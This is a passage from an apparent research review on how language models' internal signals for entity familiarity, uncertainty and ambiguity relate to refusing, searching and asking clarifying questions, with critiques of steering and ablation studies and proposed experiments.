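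### Opposite asymmetries in Gemma and Llama

In Llama, setting the activation along the difference-of-means direction to a value typical of unknown entities is nearly enough to make the model decline questions about entities it knows, but removing that value from unknown entities has little effect. In Gemma, removing the value eliminates most of the difference between known and unknown entities, but adding it to known entities produces only about a quarter of that difference.

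The hypothetical models in the first section show how both patterns can arise. Gemma resembles Model E, which acts only if two signals are both high, and Gemma's rescue ratio of 0.09 is consistent with this.

Llama only partly resembles Model D, which acts if either signal is high. Restoring a signal brought back about a quarter of the effect in Llama, compared with all of it in Model D. Che and Li suggest that later components may compensate for edits, which could cause both the removal and rescue tests to underestimate the direction's real contribution.

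The Llama result is the best evidence among these experiments that an unfamiliarity signal can trigger a refusal at natural values. But a difference-of-means direction may also reflect other differences between the groups, such as unknown names containing rarer fragments, and matching the pairs only by type of question doesn't remove these differences.

### Positive controls and ways of writing a value

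Che and Li also tested whether edits within the natural range can change behaviour, because the latents' small effects would mean little if such edits never did. They fitted a refusal direction in Gemma from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. Setting the activation along this direction to its average refusal value, at one layer and one token, raised refusals by 29 percentage points on 100 prompts.

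A single edit to the refusal direction can also miss much of its effect. Moving the direction to the average "answer" value at the same layer and token lowered refusals by only 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

The other control concerns subject–verb agreement, such as writing "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Earlier researchers had identified features for this in Pythia-70M, a very small model. Che and Li exchanged the values of 147 of these features between singular and plural sentences, using new nouns. Switching the noun itself between singular and plural normally shifts the model's relative score for the two verb forms by 7.32. Installation and removal each accounted for about 95% of this shift, whereas random sets of features shifted the score by at most 0.65.

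These results also depended on how the researchers wrote the values into the model. Che and Li compared two procedures, one based on the autoencoder's decoder, which holds the latents' directions, and one on its encoder, which reads their values:

- The *decoder update* adds the requested change in each latent along its decoder direction. Because the directions overlap, reading the edited activation with the encoder gives slightly different values from those requested.
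- The *encoder-constrained update* searches for a change to the residual stream after which the encoder reads almost exactly the requested values.

The encoder-constrained update matched the requested values thousands of times more closely but reproduced the behaviour less well. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal stayed about the same. This happened because the model's later layers read the residual stream and never use the autoencoder's encoder. Two edits can give a latent the same value but leave the residual stream in different states, only one of which resembles what a real sentence produces.

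The ratios for the entity latents therefore apply to one procedure for setting the latents' values. A different procedure might raise the ratios somewhat. In the agreement experiment, the choice of procedure changed installation by 0.15, and a change of that size would not turn 0.12 into a large effect.

### In defence of the original claim

Ferrando and colleagues could reply that each latent is a poor measure of a real signal spread over many features. The comparison with grammar is uneven, because Che and Li edited 147 agreement features across six layers but only one entity latent at a time. A fairer test would exchange the values of a whole set of entity-recognition latents together. The experiment with aliases also supports this reply, since the whole residual stream vector carried nearly all of the gain that the single latent missed. But that vector also contains facts about the game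 or person named, so its success doesn't isolate a recognition signal.

Other studies confirm that a latent can be good at detecting unfamiliar names but useless for controlling refusals. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of made-up entities and no real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined. In Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, the best entity latent in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B had an AUC of 0.81, but steering it did not make the model's refusals match its knowledge any better.

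Directions built from averages also have inconsistent effects. Galeone and colleagues fitted a difference-of-means direction at the last token of the prompt. It separated real from made-up entities perfectly, yet adding it made Gemma 2 2B decline less often. Che and Li took their direction for the same model from the entity token, and removing the "unknown" value there lowered refusals, as expected. Where in the prompt researchers measure and edit the signal may matter as much as how well it detects unfamiliar names.

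*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides the clearest recent support for a broader signal. Steering Gemma-4-12B along a single familiarity direction in one layer raised refusals from 24% to 100% on well-known Polish entities and lowered them from 73% to 0% on unknown ones. This is strong evidence that the direction can control refusals both ways, and an installation test would show how much of that control remains at natural values.

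Brzezinka also looked at refusals without steering. Gemma declined to answer questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those with low familiarity scores. Among unfamiliar names, the score hardly predicted refusals, although a probe on later layers could predict them. Familiarity may therefore influence refusals without fully determining them.

The other argument that the model uses the unknown-entity direction is that its signal may be redundant. Removing a direction at a single token can miss most of its effect, as happened with the refusal direction. Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights to block the unknown-entity direction everywhere, and refusals fell substantially. Che and Li removed it at only one token, so their result can't rule out that the model genuinely uses it. Studies that ablate whole circuits, covered in the next section, address this more directly.

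The original experiments establish that these latents track recognition and can control refusals when steered strongly. The audit makes it unlikely that either latent alone, at the entity token, accounts for most of Gemma's ordinary refusals. A distributed recognition signal could still account for most of them, and the difference-of-means results in both models suggest that something at the entity token contributes.

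### The same test with a search tool

About a quarter of the responses that Che and Li counted as refusals under the published steering, 79 of 316, claimed an inability, such as having no access to the information. A search tool would provide that access. The same signal might therefore lead to a search when a tool is available, but this needs its own test. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Find out which entities a model knows by asking about them without the tool. Pair known entities with unknown ones of the same type, and match the length and rarity of their names as closely as possible.
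2. Ask the same questions with the search tool available, and measure the natural difference in how often the model searches. Continue only if there is a clear difference.
3. Exchange the feature's values at the entity token, and calculate the installation and removal ratios with searches in place of refusals. Then run the rescue test.
4. As controls, copy the entire residual stream vector, and make a change of the same size in a random direction. Also move the activation towards a tool call by a natural amount, using a vector like Gong and colleagues', to confirm that an edit of ordinary size can change the number of searches.

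The tool's description normally comes before the question, so the activation at the name can depend on that description. Both prompts in a pair must therefore contain the same description.

The experiment could end at the check in the second step. If a model searches equally often for known and unknown entities, Δ is zero and there is no difference to attribute to the feature. Chen, Siu and colleagues found almost exactly this in Qwen3-4B. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) similarly reports that models' own judgement of whether they need help doesn't consistently predict their tool use.

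Llama 3.1 8B is a better candidate. It had the 22-point gap in search rates that Cheng and colleagues found between questions where it needed to search and questions where it didn't, and installation had its largest effect on refusals in this model. With 400 pairs and a natural difference of that size, an installation ratio would have a margin of error of roughly 0.17, assuming the edit changes the model's decision on about as many questions as the latent edits did in Gemma. That margin is small enough to distinguish a ratio of 0.9 from one of 0.1.

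Researchers would also have to count answers, refusals and searches separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model searches on 20% of questions about known entities and refuses 5%, while it searches on 42% of questions about unknown entities and refuses 25%. If installation raised searches to 38% and left refusals at 5%, the ratio for searching would be 18/22, or 0.82. If it instead raised refusals to 24% and searches only to 21%, the ratio would be 0.95 for refusing but 0.05 for searching. The feature would then be nearly sufficient for the refusals that Ferrando, Che and their colleagues studied, and almost irrelevant to the decision to search.

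A version with aliases would ask for the same missing fact about the same game in two prompts, calling the game *Battlefield Play4Free* in one and "BFP4F" in the other, with the search tool available in both. If the model searched more often when given the alias, the fact's obscurity could not explain the difference. Copying a recognition feature's value from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt would then show how much of the extra searching depends on that feature.

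## What ablating uncertainty circuits and features changes

Steering alone can't show that a model relies on a signal. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), researchers steered models along a direction that separates questions a given passage answers from questions it doesn't. At the strongest setting, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of the answerable ones. The direction therefore controls abstention, but only removing it could show whether the models rely on it to abstain when they aren't steered.

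*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) reports an early test in which researchers identified and erased the directions that encode answerability in the model Flan-UL2. The model's F1 score for telling answerable from unanswerable questions, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The erased directions evidently mattered, but the score would also fall if the edit made the model worse at reading passages.

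To test whether a model searches because of its uncertainty signal, an ablation has to remove the signal and leave the model's ability to answer intact. Otherwise, a change in searching could come from damage to that ability. If the signal causes the searching, the model should answer more questions from memory after the ablation, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

### Probed confidence and accuracy respond to the same edits

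In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models compute their answers and their uncertainty in the same parts of the network. They used eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and five question-answering datasets. Each model answered every question 32 times. They then trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's activations at the last token of the question.

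Next they changed the models internally and recorded both the probability of a correct answer, m, and the probe's output, p. In *causal tracing*, they blanked out the words that name the subject of a question, such as "Terence Blanchard", and then restored the original activation at one location at a time. If confidence and answers come from the same places, restoring a location should bring back the same fraction of each:

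[m(restored) − m(blanked)] / [m(original) − m(blanked)] = [p(restored) − p(blanked)] / [p(original) − p(blanked)]

In most cases this prediction explained over 60% of the variation in m between locations. It did better than chance in 403 of 414 tests, each on one model and one question.

The ablation results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Setting the output of a single attention or MLP layer to zero changed accuracy and probed confidence by related amounts in 36 of 38 model-dataset combinations, though the median R² (the share of variation explained) was only 0.33. The researchers also zeroed random subsets of layers to estimate each layer's separate effects on m and p. The two sets of effects were related in 31 of 32 combinations, with R² between 0.06 and 0.53.

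Teplica and colleagues conclude that the two computations largely share their circuits, but they ablated whole layers, and one layer can carry many separate features. In one case, however, probed confidence rose while the probability of the right answer fell. This happened when they restored only the word "Google" in a question about who owns Google Street View, and the probability fell below its level with the words blanked out.

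The overlap is partly expected if the uncertainty signal is good. A model that tracks its own knowledge should become less confident about a fact when an edit erases it, so the better the signal is, the harder it is to damage recall without also changing the signal. In 27 of the 38 combinations, the average probe output still estimated accuracy better than chance after the ablation.

### How damaged recall could hide an effect on searching

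None of these models had a search tool. Suppose a model with one uses it on 40% of hard questions, and a researcher zeroes a layer that carries both facts and uncertainty. Suppose that losing the uncertainty signal lowers the search rate by 15 percentage points, but losing the facts raises it by 15 because the model fails to recall more answers and detects this through some other signal. The rate would stay at 40%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the layer has no role in searching. If losing the facts had the larger effect, the model would search more often, and the layer would appear to suppress searching.

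Ablation can also reduce searching by damaging the model's general abilities. Teplica and colleagues warn that zeroing an early or late MLP layer sometimes leaves a model unable to write coherent text. Such a model can't produce a valid search call either, so its searches would fall as they would if it had lost its uncertainty signal. A change in searching is evidence about uncertainty only if the edited model can still recall facts and use the tool.

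### Sorting features by confidence and correctness

Smaller edits might avoid the problem. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, worked with individual sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured uncertainty on multiple-choice questions as the entropy of the four answer probabilities. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, which gives four groups:

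| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

A feature tracks uncertainty if it is more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and it tracks error if it is more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. Patel and colleagues call a feature *pure uncertainty* if only the first difference is statistically significant, *pure incorrectness* if only the second is, and *confounded* if both are. They found 700 pure uncertainty, 255 pure incorrectness and 102 confounded features in Llama, and 7,766, 3,778 and 934 respectively in Gemma.

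They then set features to zero at the last token of the prompt. Some pure uncertainty features were important for answering. Suppressing the most important one in each model lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma. Suppressing pure incorrectness features had almost no effect. Of the 137 tested one at a time in Llama, 68% left accuracy practically unchanged, and the average change was −0.03 points.

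The researchers first selected the confounded features whose individual removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. They then suppressed these features together on held-out questions and compared the result with that of suppressing random features that had passed the same screen.

| Features suppressed | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
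| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Confounded (55 in Llama, 39 in Gemma) | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The screen for accuracy is essential. When the researchers selected Llama's confounded features by entropy alone, suppressing them cost 10.8 points of accuracy.

### How separable are uncertainty and competence?

Llama still got 37% of its answers wrong, so the drop in entropy that Patel and colleagues present as an improvement must have included greater confidence in many wrong answers. This is a drawback in a deployed model but useful in an experiment on searching, which requires a model that expresses less uncertainty while answering just as accurately as before.

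The pure uncertainty features are a second candidate, although the study describes them as "functionally essential". In Llama, 63 of the 160 tested passed the screen, and suppressing all 63 together lowered entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy. Only some of what tracks uncertainty is therefore separable from the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. This is compatible with *SCIURus*, because separable features can be in the same layer.

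*Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested steering in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in its text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Steering along a probe's direction changed how strongly the model endorsed its own answers to 200 mathematics problems, but did not detectably change how many it got right.

The feature labels in Patel and colleagues' study are somewhat uncertain. The researchers called a feature pure if it was significant on one comparison but not the other, but a non-significant result doesn't show that the feature is unrelated to the other comparison. When they split the questions at the median entropy, only 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features kept their label, and most of the others became confounded. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. Ablating features that were labeled by chance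 would have no effect, so such features could explain part of the null result on incorrectness.

Entropy also differs from a signal the model could use to decide whether to search. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that adjust how spread out the output probabilities are. Suppressing features near the output may sharpen those probabilities without changing an earlier uncertainty signal. Llama's most damaging pure uncertainty feature is in the last of its 32 layers, whereas most of the difference that Gong and colleagues traced for tool calls in Qwen3-8B had formed by layer 23 of 36.

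Patel and colleagues gave the unedited Llama a fifth option, "I don't know". The model chose it on 8.8% of questions and got 63.7% of the rest right. When a classifier that read three confounded features withheld a similar share of answers instead, accuracy on the rest was 66.0%. They did not suppress the confounded features with the fifth option available, which would have tested whether the model uses them to abstain.

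### Circuits for hedging and abstaining

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found a much larger effect from ablation. Each of their stories leaves one or two boxes where a pencil or a stamp could be, so Qwen3-4B should answer that the object "is" in a box if only one is possible and "might be" if two are. They scaled down 20 transcoder features linked to uncertainty on 206 stories where the model had hedged correctly. The model still hedged correctly on 69% of these stories with the features at three quarters of their strength, 39% at half, 16% at a quarter and 0% at zero. When they scaled down random features instead, the figure stayed at about 99%.

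The stories contain all the relevant facts, so answering didn't depend on stored knowledge that the edit could have damaged. But several of the features have labels like "could" and "may", and zeroing them may have removed the model's words for uncertainty rather than the uncertainty itself. Tripling the same features turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know", which suggests that they do more than produce those words and is evidence that they help control whether the model abstains. The researchers did not report zeroing them in the version of the task that allows "I don't know", which would test whether the model relies on them when it can abstain.

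Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched ten models for the components that control whether they answer or abstain. They measured this choice as a margin, the highest score of any token that could begin an answer minus the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention. They gave every attention head and MLP layer an adjustable gate, and trained the gates to raise this margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. A median of 5.2% of components mattered enough for their gates to resist pressure to open or close. Components that favour answering act in earlier layers, and components that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold hardly reduced unsupported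 answers.

Nguyen and colleagues selected these components by their effect on whether the model answers or abstains. Removing them could therefore change that choice even if they represent only the decision, not the uncertainty that leads to it. The steering vector in the Gemma abstention experiment has the same weakness.

### Inert features and backup components

An ablation may change nothing because other parts of the network compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another changed its output to make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads in models of several sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

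Redundancy also depends on the autoencoder that supplies the features. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to one word and checked how highly the same layer still ranked that word. With LlamaScope, the family of autoencoders that Patel and colleagues used for Llama, the word stayed within twice its original rank for about 98% of the features in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 62% for GemmaScope on Gemma-2-9B. Some of the incorrectness features that seemed inert in Llama may therefore have had backups. Patel and colleagues suppressed these features one at a time, so suppressing them in groups could test this. Backups are a less convincing explanation for Gemma, where the average effect was just as small.

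The way researchers choose features adds to the uncertainty. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared two ways of predicting how zeroing a feature would change a model's output. In cases where the ablation had any effect, predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change, had the right sign 91 to 97% of the time, compared with only 17 to 35% for predictions from a linear probe. The differences in activation that Patel and colleagues used are therefore a poor guide to what removing a feature will change.

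### Replacement values and matched controls

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a layer's output. For a sparse-autoencoder feature, however, zero is often an ordinary value, because most features are inactive most of the time. *Mean ablation* inserts an average instead, which keeps the typical level of a signal but removes whatever distinguishes one question from another.

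The choice of replacement value can reverse the apparent effect on searching. Model A in the first section searches when its uncertainty signal u is above 0.5, and u is 0.2 on easy questions and 0.8 on hard ones. If a researcher sets u to zero, the model never searches. If the researcher instead sets u to 0.55, the average from a sample with slightly more hard questions than easy ones, the model always searches. Both interventions eliminate the difference in search rate between hard and easy questions, so that difference is a better outcome measure than the total number of searches.

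In their study of stated confidence, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing the activation at the line break after an answer with the average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This only partly disrupted the model's confidence ratings, and the same edit one token later had no effect. They suggest that other layers still carried the information or that other pathways compensated for its loss. Either may also have happened when ablation had little effect on delegation.

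Random controls need matching too. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which introduced the method of erasing a property to see whether a model uses it, removes an equal number of random directions as a comparison, but matching the number isn't always enough. Patel and colleagues matched their random features by number and layer, whereas Cho and colleagues also required each control to have an average activation within a factor of two of its matched feature's. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that about 1% of active features help to reconstruct the direction in which activations vary most, and that these features account for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of all ablation damage. If a few of them track uncertainty, removing them could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, and a small random sample would seldom include any such features.

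### An ablation experiment with a search tool

Llama-3.1-8B is again a good candidate, with Cheng and colleagues' search rates of 43% when it needed to search and 21% when it didn't. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Pair known and unknown questions as in the proposed test of entity features. Here, "known" means right in all ten tries without the tool, and "unknown" means that the answers vary and are mostly wrong. Divide the pairs into separate sets for finding features, screening them and running the test.
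2. Find features that differ within the pairs while no search tool is available, so that they can't include a decision to search.
3. Screen the features as a group. Keep a set only if replacing its values makes a newly trained probe for uncertainty fail in later layers, while the model still recalls the facts it knew.
4. Offer the tool and replace the features' values with their average on known questions. This should make every question look familiar to the model. Compare the result with many random sets, matched for layer, activation and size of edit.

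Accuracy alone is not sensitive enough for the third step. The known questions were chosen because the model answers them correctly, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows that accuracy can stay near its ceiling despite large losses of confidence, as long as the top answer doesn't change. The probability of the correct answer is a more sensitive measure. For the same reason, researchers should record the probability of a search call as well as the number of searches.

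They should also include direct instructions to search, which any model that can still use the tool should follow. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, with Cheng and colleagues' rates as the starting point.

| Hypothesis | Searches, known | Searches, unknown | Recall without the tool | Follows instructions to search | Probe still finds uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the signal | Stays at 21% | Falls towards 21% | Intact | Yes | No |
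| The model uses other cues | Stays at 21% | Stays at 43% | Intact | Yes | No |
| A backup carries the signal | Stays at 21% | Stays at 43% | Intact | Yes | Yes |
| The edit damages recall | Rises | Stays high | Worse | Yes | Yes |
| The edit damages tool use | Falls | Falls | Intact | Less often | Either |

Damage to recall would narrow the gap in search rates between known and unknown questions, just as losing the uncertainty signal would, but it would do so by raising searches on known questions, so the two rates have to be reported separately. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) applies a similarly strict standard to grammar. It requires an ablation to affect ungrammatical sentences, leave grammatical ones alone, and affect the ungrammatical ones more, and it counts failure on any of these criteria as a failure of the hypothesis.

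With 400 pairs, the test could detect a partial effect. If the edit changed the decision on 80 of the unknown questions, in either direction, the standard error of the net change would be about √80/400, or 2.2 percentage points. A drop from 43% to 32%, half of the gap, would be five times the standard error.

The screening step may reject every set of features, as *SCIURus* would suggest if uncertainty and recall are inseparable at this finer scale too. Researchers could then compare two edits that damage recall equally but disturb the uncertainty probe by very different amounts. If the edit that disturbs the probe more also reduces searches on unknown questions more, damage to recall can't explain the difference.

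## Ambiguity signals and clarifying questions

If a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, a web search can find the casts of both films, but only the user knows which film they meant. Clarification helps only if the model detects the ambiguity, asks about it, and uses the reply well. A model can do one of these without the others, and most experiments measure only one or two.

### Labelling a question as ambiguous and asking about it

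Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured detecting ambiguity and asking clarifying questions separately. They sampled 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of search-engine queries in which annotators marked those with several valid answers.

In one condition, ten models answered the questions, and another model checked each response for an answer, a refusal and a clarifying question. In a separate condition, the models received an explanation of what makes a question ambiguous and instructions to label each question. The table gives the results for six of the models when they had no retrieved documents.

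| Model | Labelled ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Labelled ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
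| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

All ten models rarely asked for clarification, doing so on 0.2% to 4.9% of ambiguous questions, and none refused more than 1.7% of them. GPT-4o labelled about 462 of the 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only 3.

Su and Cardie describe this as "knowing but not showing". The "not showing" part is clear, but the first column overstates how well the models detected ambiguity, because most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% in that column. The gap between the first two columns is a better measure of detection, and it ranges from 24 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to less than 2 for Qwen2.5-14B. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but about as often on clear questions as on ambiguous ones.

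The models were also instructed to answer in one condition and to look for alternative readings in the other. They may consider a second reading only when the prompt tells them to. If so, they had not recognized the ambiguity when they answered and could not have acted on it. The gap between recognizing ambiguity and acting on it resembles the gap between needing a tool and calling it, and the evidence for both has a similar weakness.

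Some models may also have known only one of the possible answers. AmbigQA includes an average of about 4.3 specific rewrites for each ambiguous question, and GPT-4.1 answered all the rewrites correctly for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions. This figure exaggerates how often the model lacked a reason to ask, since knowing two answers would be reason enough. Still, in Tang and colleagues' terms, many of these questions were probably ambiguous in the world but not to the model.

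Models asked clarifying questions even less often when given retrieved documents, although the documents could reveal other readings of a question. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and the share of these questions that GPT-4o labelled as ambiguous fell from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the presence of passages as a sign that the question is answerable.

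In a newer study, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that agents asked for clarification somewhat more often. They tested three agents that search the web repeatedly and then write long reports. They removed details from research questions, such as the population of interest or the name of a species. When they removed every kind of detail they could, an agent built on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 12.6 to 18.1% of runs, depending on the benchmark. The other two agents, built on smaller models, asked in at most 2%.

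The agents usually searched more widely instead of asking. They switched between aspects of the topic more often, narrowed their searches less, and took fewer of their search terms from the user's question. One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, one agent's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score for meeting the user's original needs fell from 0.83 to 0.42. An uncertainty signal that makes an agent search more may therefore be unhelpful when only the user has the missing information.

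### Detecting ambiguity from one to three numbers

If models rarely ask, their activations may still carry an ambiguity signal. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, found that one to three "neurons" were enough to detect ambiguity in three open models. By a neuron they mean one entry of the residual stream vector, which has thousands of entries. They found these entries as follows:

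1. They averaged the layer-14 activations over all the tokens of each prompt, then trained a linear probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions.
2. They ranked the entries by the absolute size of the probe's weights and added random noise to the top k. They chose the k that reduced the probe's accuracy most.
3. They trained a new probe on those k entries alone and tested it on 1,000 new questions of each kind.

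They then steered the models on 500 ambiguous questions that each model normally answered directly. The table gives the results on AmbigQA. The last two columns show how often steering turned a direct answer into an *abstention*, which includes both clarifying questions and refusals.

| Model | Entries chosen | Probe accuracy, chosen entries | Probe accuracy, all entries | Abstained, chosen entries steered | Abstained, all entries steered |
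|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 90.3% | 93.3% | 18.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 88.6% | 90.7% | 52.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 92.0% | 95.3% | 13.2% | 53.6% |

The chosen entries may simply measure question length, which could explain the impressive detection results. Each clear question in the dataset is an ambiguous one rewritten with a detail added, so the clear version is usually longer. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" becomes "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?"

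Averaging activations over tokens makes prompt length easy for a probe to detect. Transformers often have a few activation entries that take enormous values at the first token and small values everywhere else. Suppose such an entry is 400 at the first token and about 0 at the others. Its average over a prompt of T tokens is about 400/T, which is 20 for a 20-token prompt and 16 for a 25-token prompt. A probe could separate short questions from long ones using this entry alone, even if the model did not represent ambiguity.

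This would explain several findings. The same entries worked on SituatedQA, another dataset in which clear questions have an added time or place. The probes reached nearly full accuracy before layer 5, and in Gemma the single entry exceeded 90% by layer 2, which is very early for a model to detect that a question has several answers. Comparing the probes with a simple token count, or testing them on ambiguous and clear questions of equal length, would show how much of the signal is independent of length.

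### What steering towards abstention changed

The steering experiment has a different problem, which is how Zhang and colleagues built the direction. They compared ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with clear questions it had answered, and took the main axis of variation. If we write A for ambiguous and C for clear, the difference between the two group averages splits into two parts:

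A(abstained) − C(answered) = [A(abstained) − A(answered)] + [A(answered) − C(answered)]

The first bracket is the difference between abstaining and answering when the question is ambiguous. The second is the difference between ambiguous and clear questions when the model answers both. Only the second excludes the decision to abstain, so it would be a better direction for testing whether ambiguity influences that decision. The vector in the Gemma abstention experiment similarly mixed confidence with the choice to abstain.

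Zhang and colleagues describe the chosen entries as highly efficient because they produced a large share of the full vector's effect. But those entries may account for much of the full vector's length, since the main axis of variation gives the most weight to entries that vary most. A fair control would steer other entries by the same total amount. Applying the same edit to clear questions would show whether its effect is specific to ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues checked only whether a classifier built on the entries would mistake clear questions for ambiguous ones.

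The outcome measure doesn't show how often the steered models asked for clarification, because the model that judged the responses accepted both requests for clarification and refusals for lack of information. One acceptable response in its instructions is "I do not have real-time information. Please check the latest news."

None of the published examples is a clarifying question. After steering, Gemma wrote that it had no access to real-time information and couldn't name the prime minister of Iraq. Llama wrote that it could not search for a particular YouTube video. Mistral, which had previously answered that Brazil has won the most men's World Cups, wrote that the answer depends on the context. A search would be the appropriate next step after Gemma's response, while Mistral's could lead to a question about which sport the user means. The 52.0% for Llama is therefore an upper limit on its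 rate of clarifying questions, and the true rate could be close to zero.

Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer 17 to 56% of the ambiguous questions on which they had previously abstained, so the entries can either increase or reduce abstention. It is still unknown whether they also influence asking clarifying questions.

### Vectors that change judgements of ambiguity

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, used a more controlled comparison, pairing ambiguous sentences with minimally edited clear versions. For example, "John and Anna are married" becomes either "John and Anna are both married" or "John and Anna are married to each other". They used 907 pairs to build difference-of-means vectors for four kinds of ambiguity, including those in a word's meaning and a sentence's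 grammar.

The prompt asked whether the sentence was ambiguous, and the model had to write "Yes" or "No". Nikas and colleagues measured its leaning towards "Yes" as

ψ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

They then measured ψ after adding the vector and after subtracting it, and took the difference. *Selectivity* is the average difference on ambiguous sentences minus the average difference on clear ones. If the average difference were 1.5 on ambiguous sentences and 1.0 on clear ones, selectivity would be 0.5.

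The researchers took the activations just after the word "Answer:", where the model is about to write "Yes" or "No", so the vector could contain a general preference for "Yes". The control is useful because such a preference should raise ψ about equally on both kinds of sentence. Positive selectivity is therefore evidence that the vector contains more than this preference. Selectivity was highest in the lower-middle layers. The researchers describe the effect as weak, and their estimate is somewhat optimistic because they used the same sentences to choose the layer with the highest selectivity and to measure that selectivity.

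In one example, the model is told to choose the current Dalai Lama's birth year from four options and mention any ambiguity. Without steering, it picks 1935 and writes that there is no ambiguity. With the vector added, it still picks 1935, but it describes the phrase "current Dalai Lama" as slightly ambiguous and invents a 15th Dalai Lama, born in 1965, as a second possibility. Its stated confidence also drops from 5 to 4 out of 5.

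The vector changed what the model wrote about ambiguity, but there was no real second reading for the model to notice. The prompt also included an invitation to comment on ambiguity. Without it, the vector might have changed only the confidence rating or had no visible effect.

Nikas and colleagues mainly wanted better confidence estimates, so they did not count clarifying questions. They also fine-tuned models with a method that penalises changes to the activations outside the space spanned by the ambiguity vectors. For Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, this reduced calibration error from 0.543 to 0.090, compared with 0.127 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.136 for the same method with random vectors. Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning, and less of it from the choice of vectors. The researchers caution that the improvement doesn't prove the vectors represent ambiguity.

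### Steering and prompting together

In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) counted clarifying questions. They used the ClearVQA dataset and vision-language models, which answer questions about images. "What color is her hair?" is clear if the picture shows one woman and ambiguous if it shows two, so ClearVQA's human labels depend on the image as well as the words.

To build the steering vector, the researchers gave the model an image, a question and two possible responses labelled A and B, one that asked for clarification and one that committed to an answer. They recorded activations with each response's letter at the end of the prompt, then averaged the difference between the two over many examples. They varied which letter marked the clarifying response so that the effect of the letters would cancel out.

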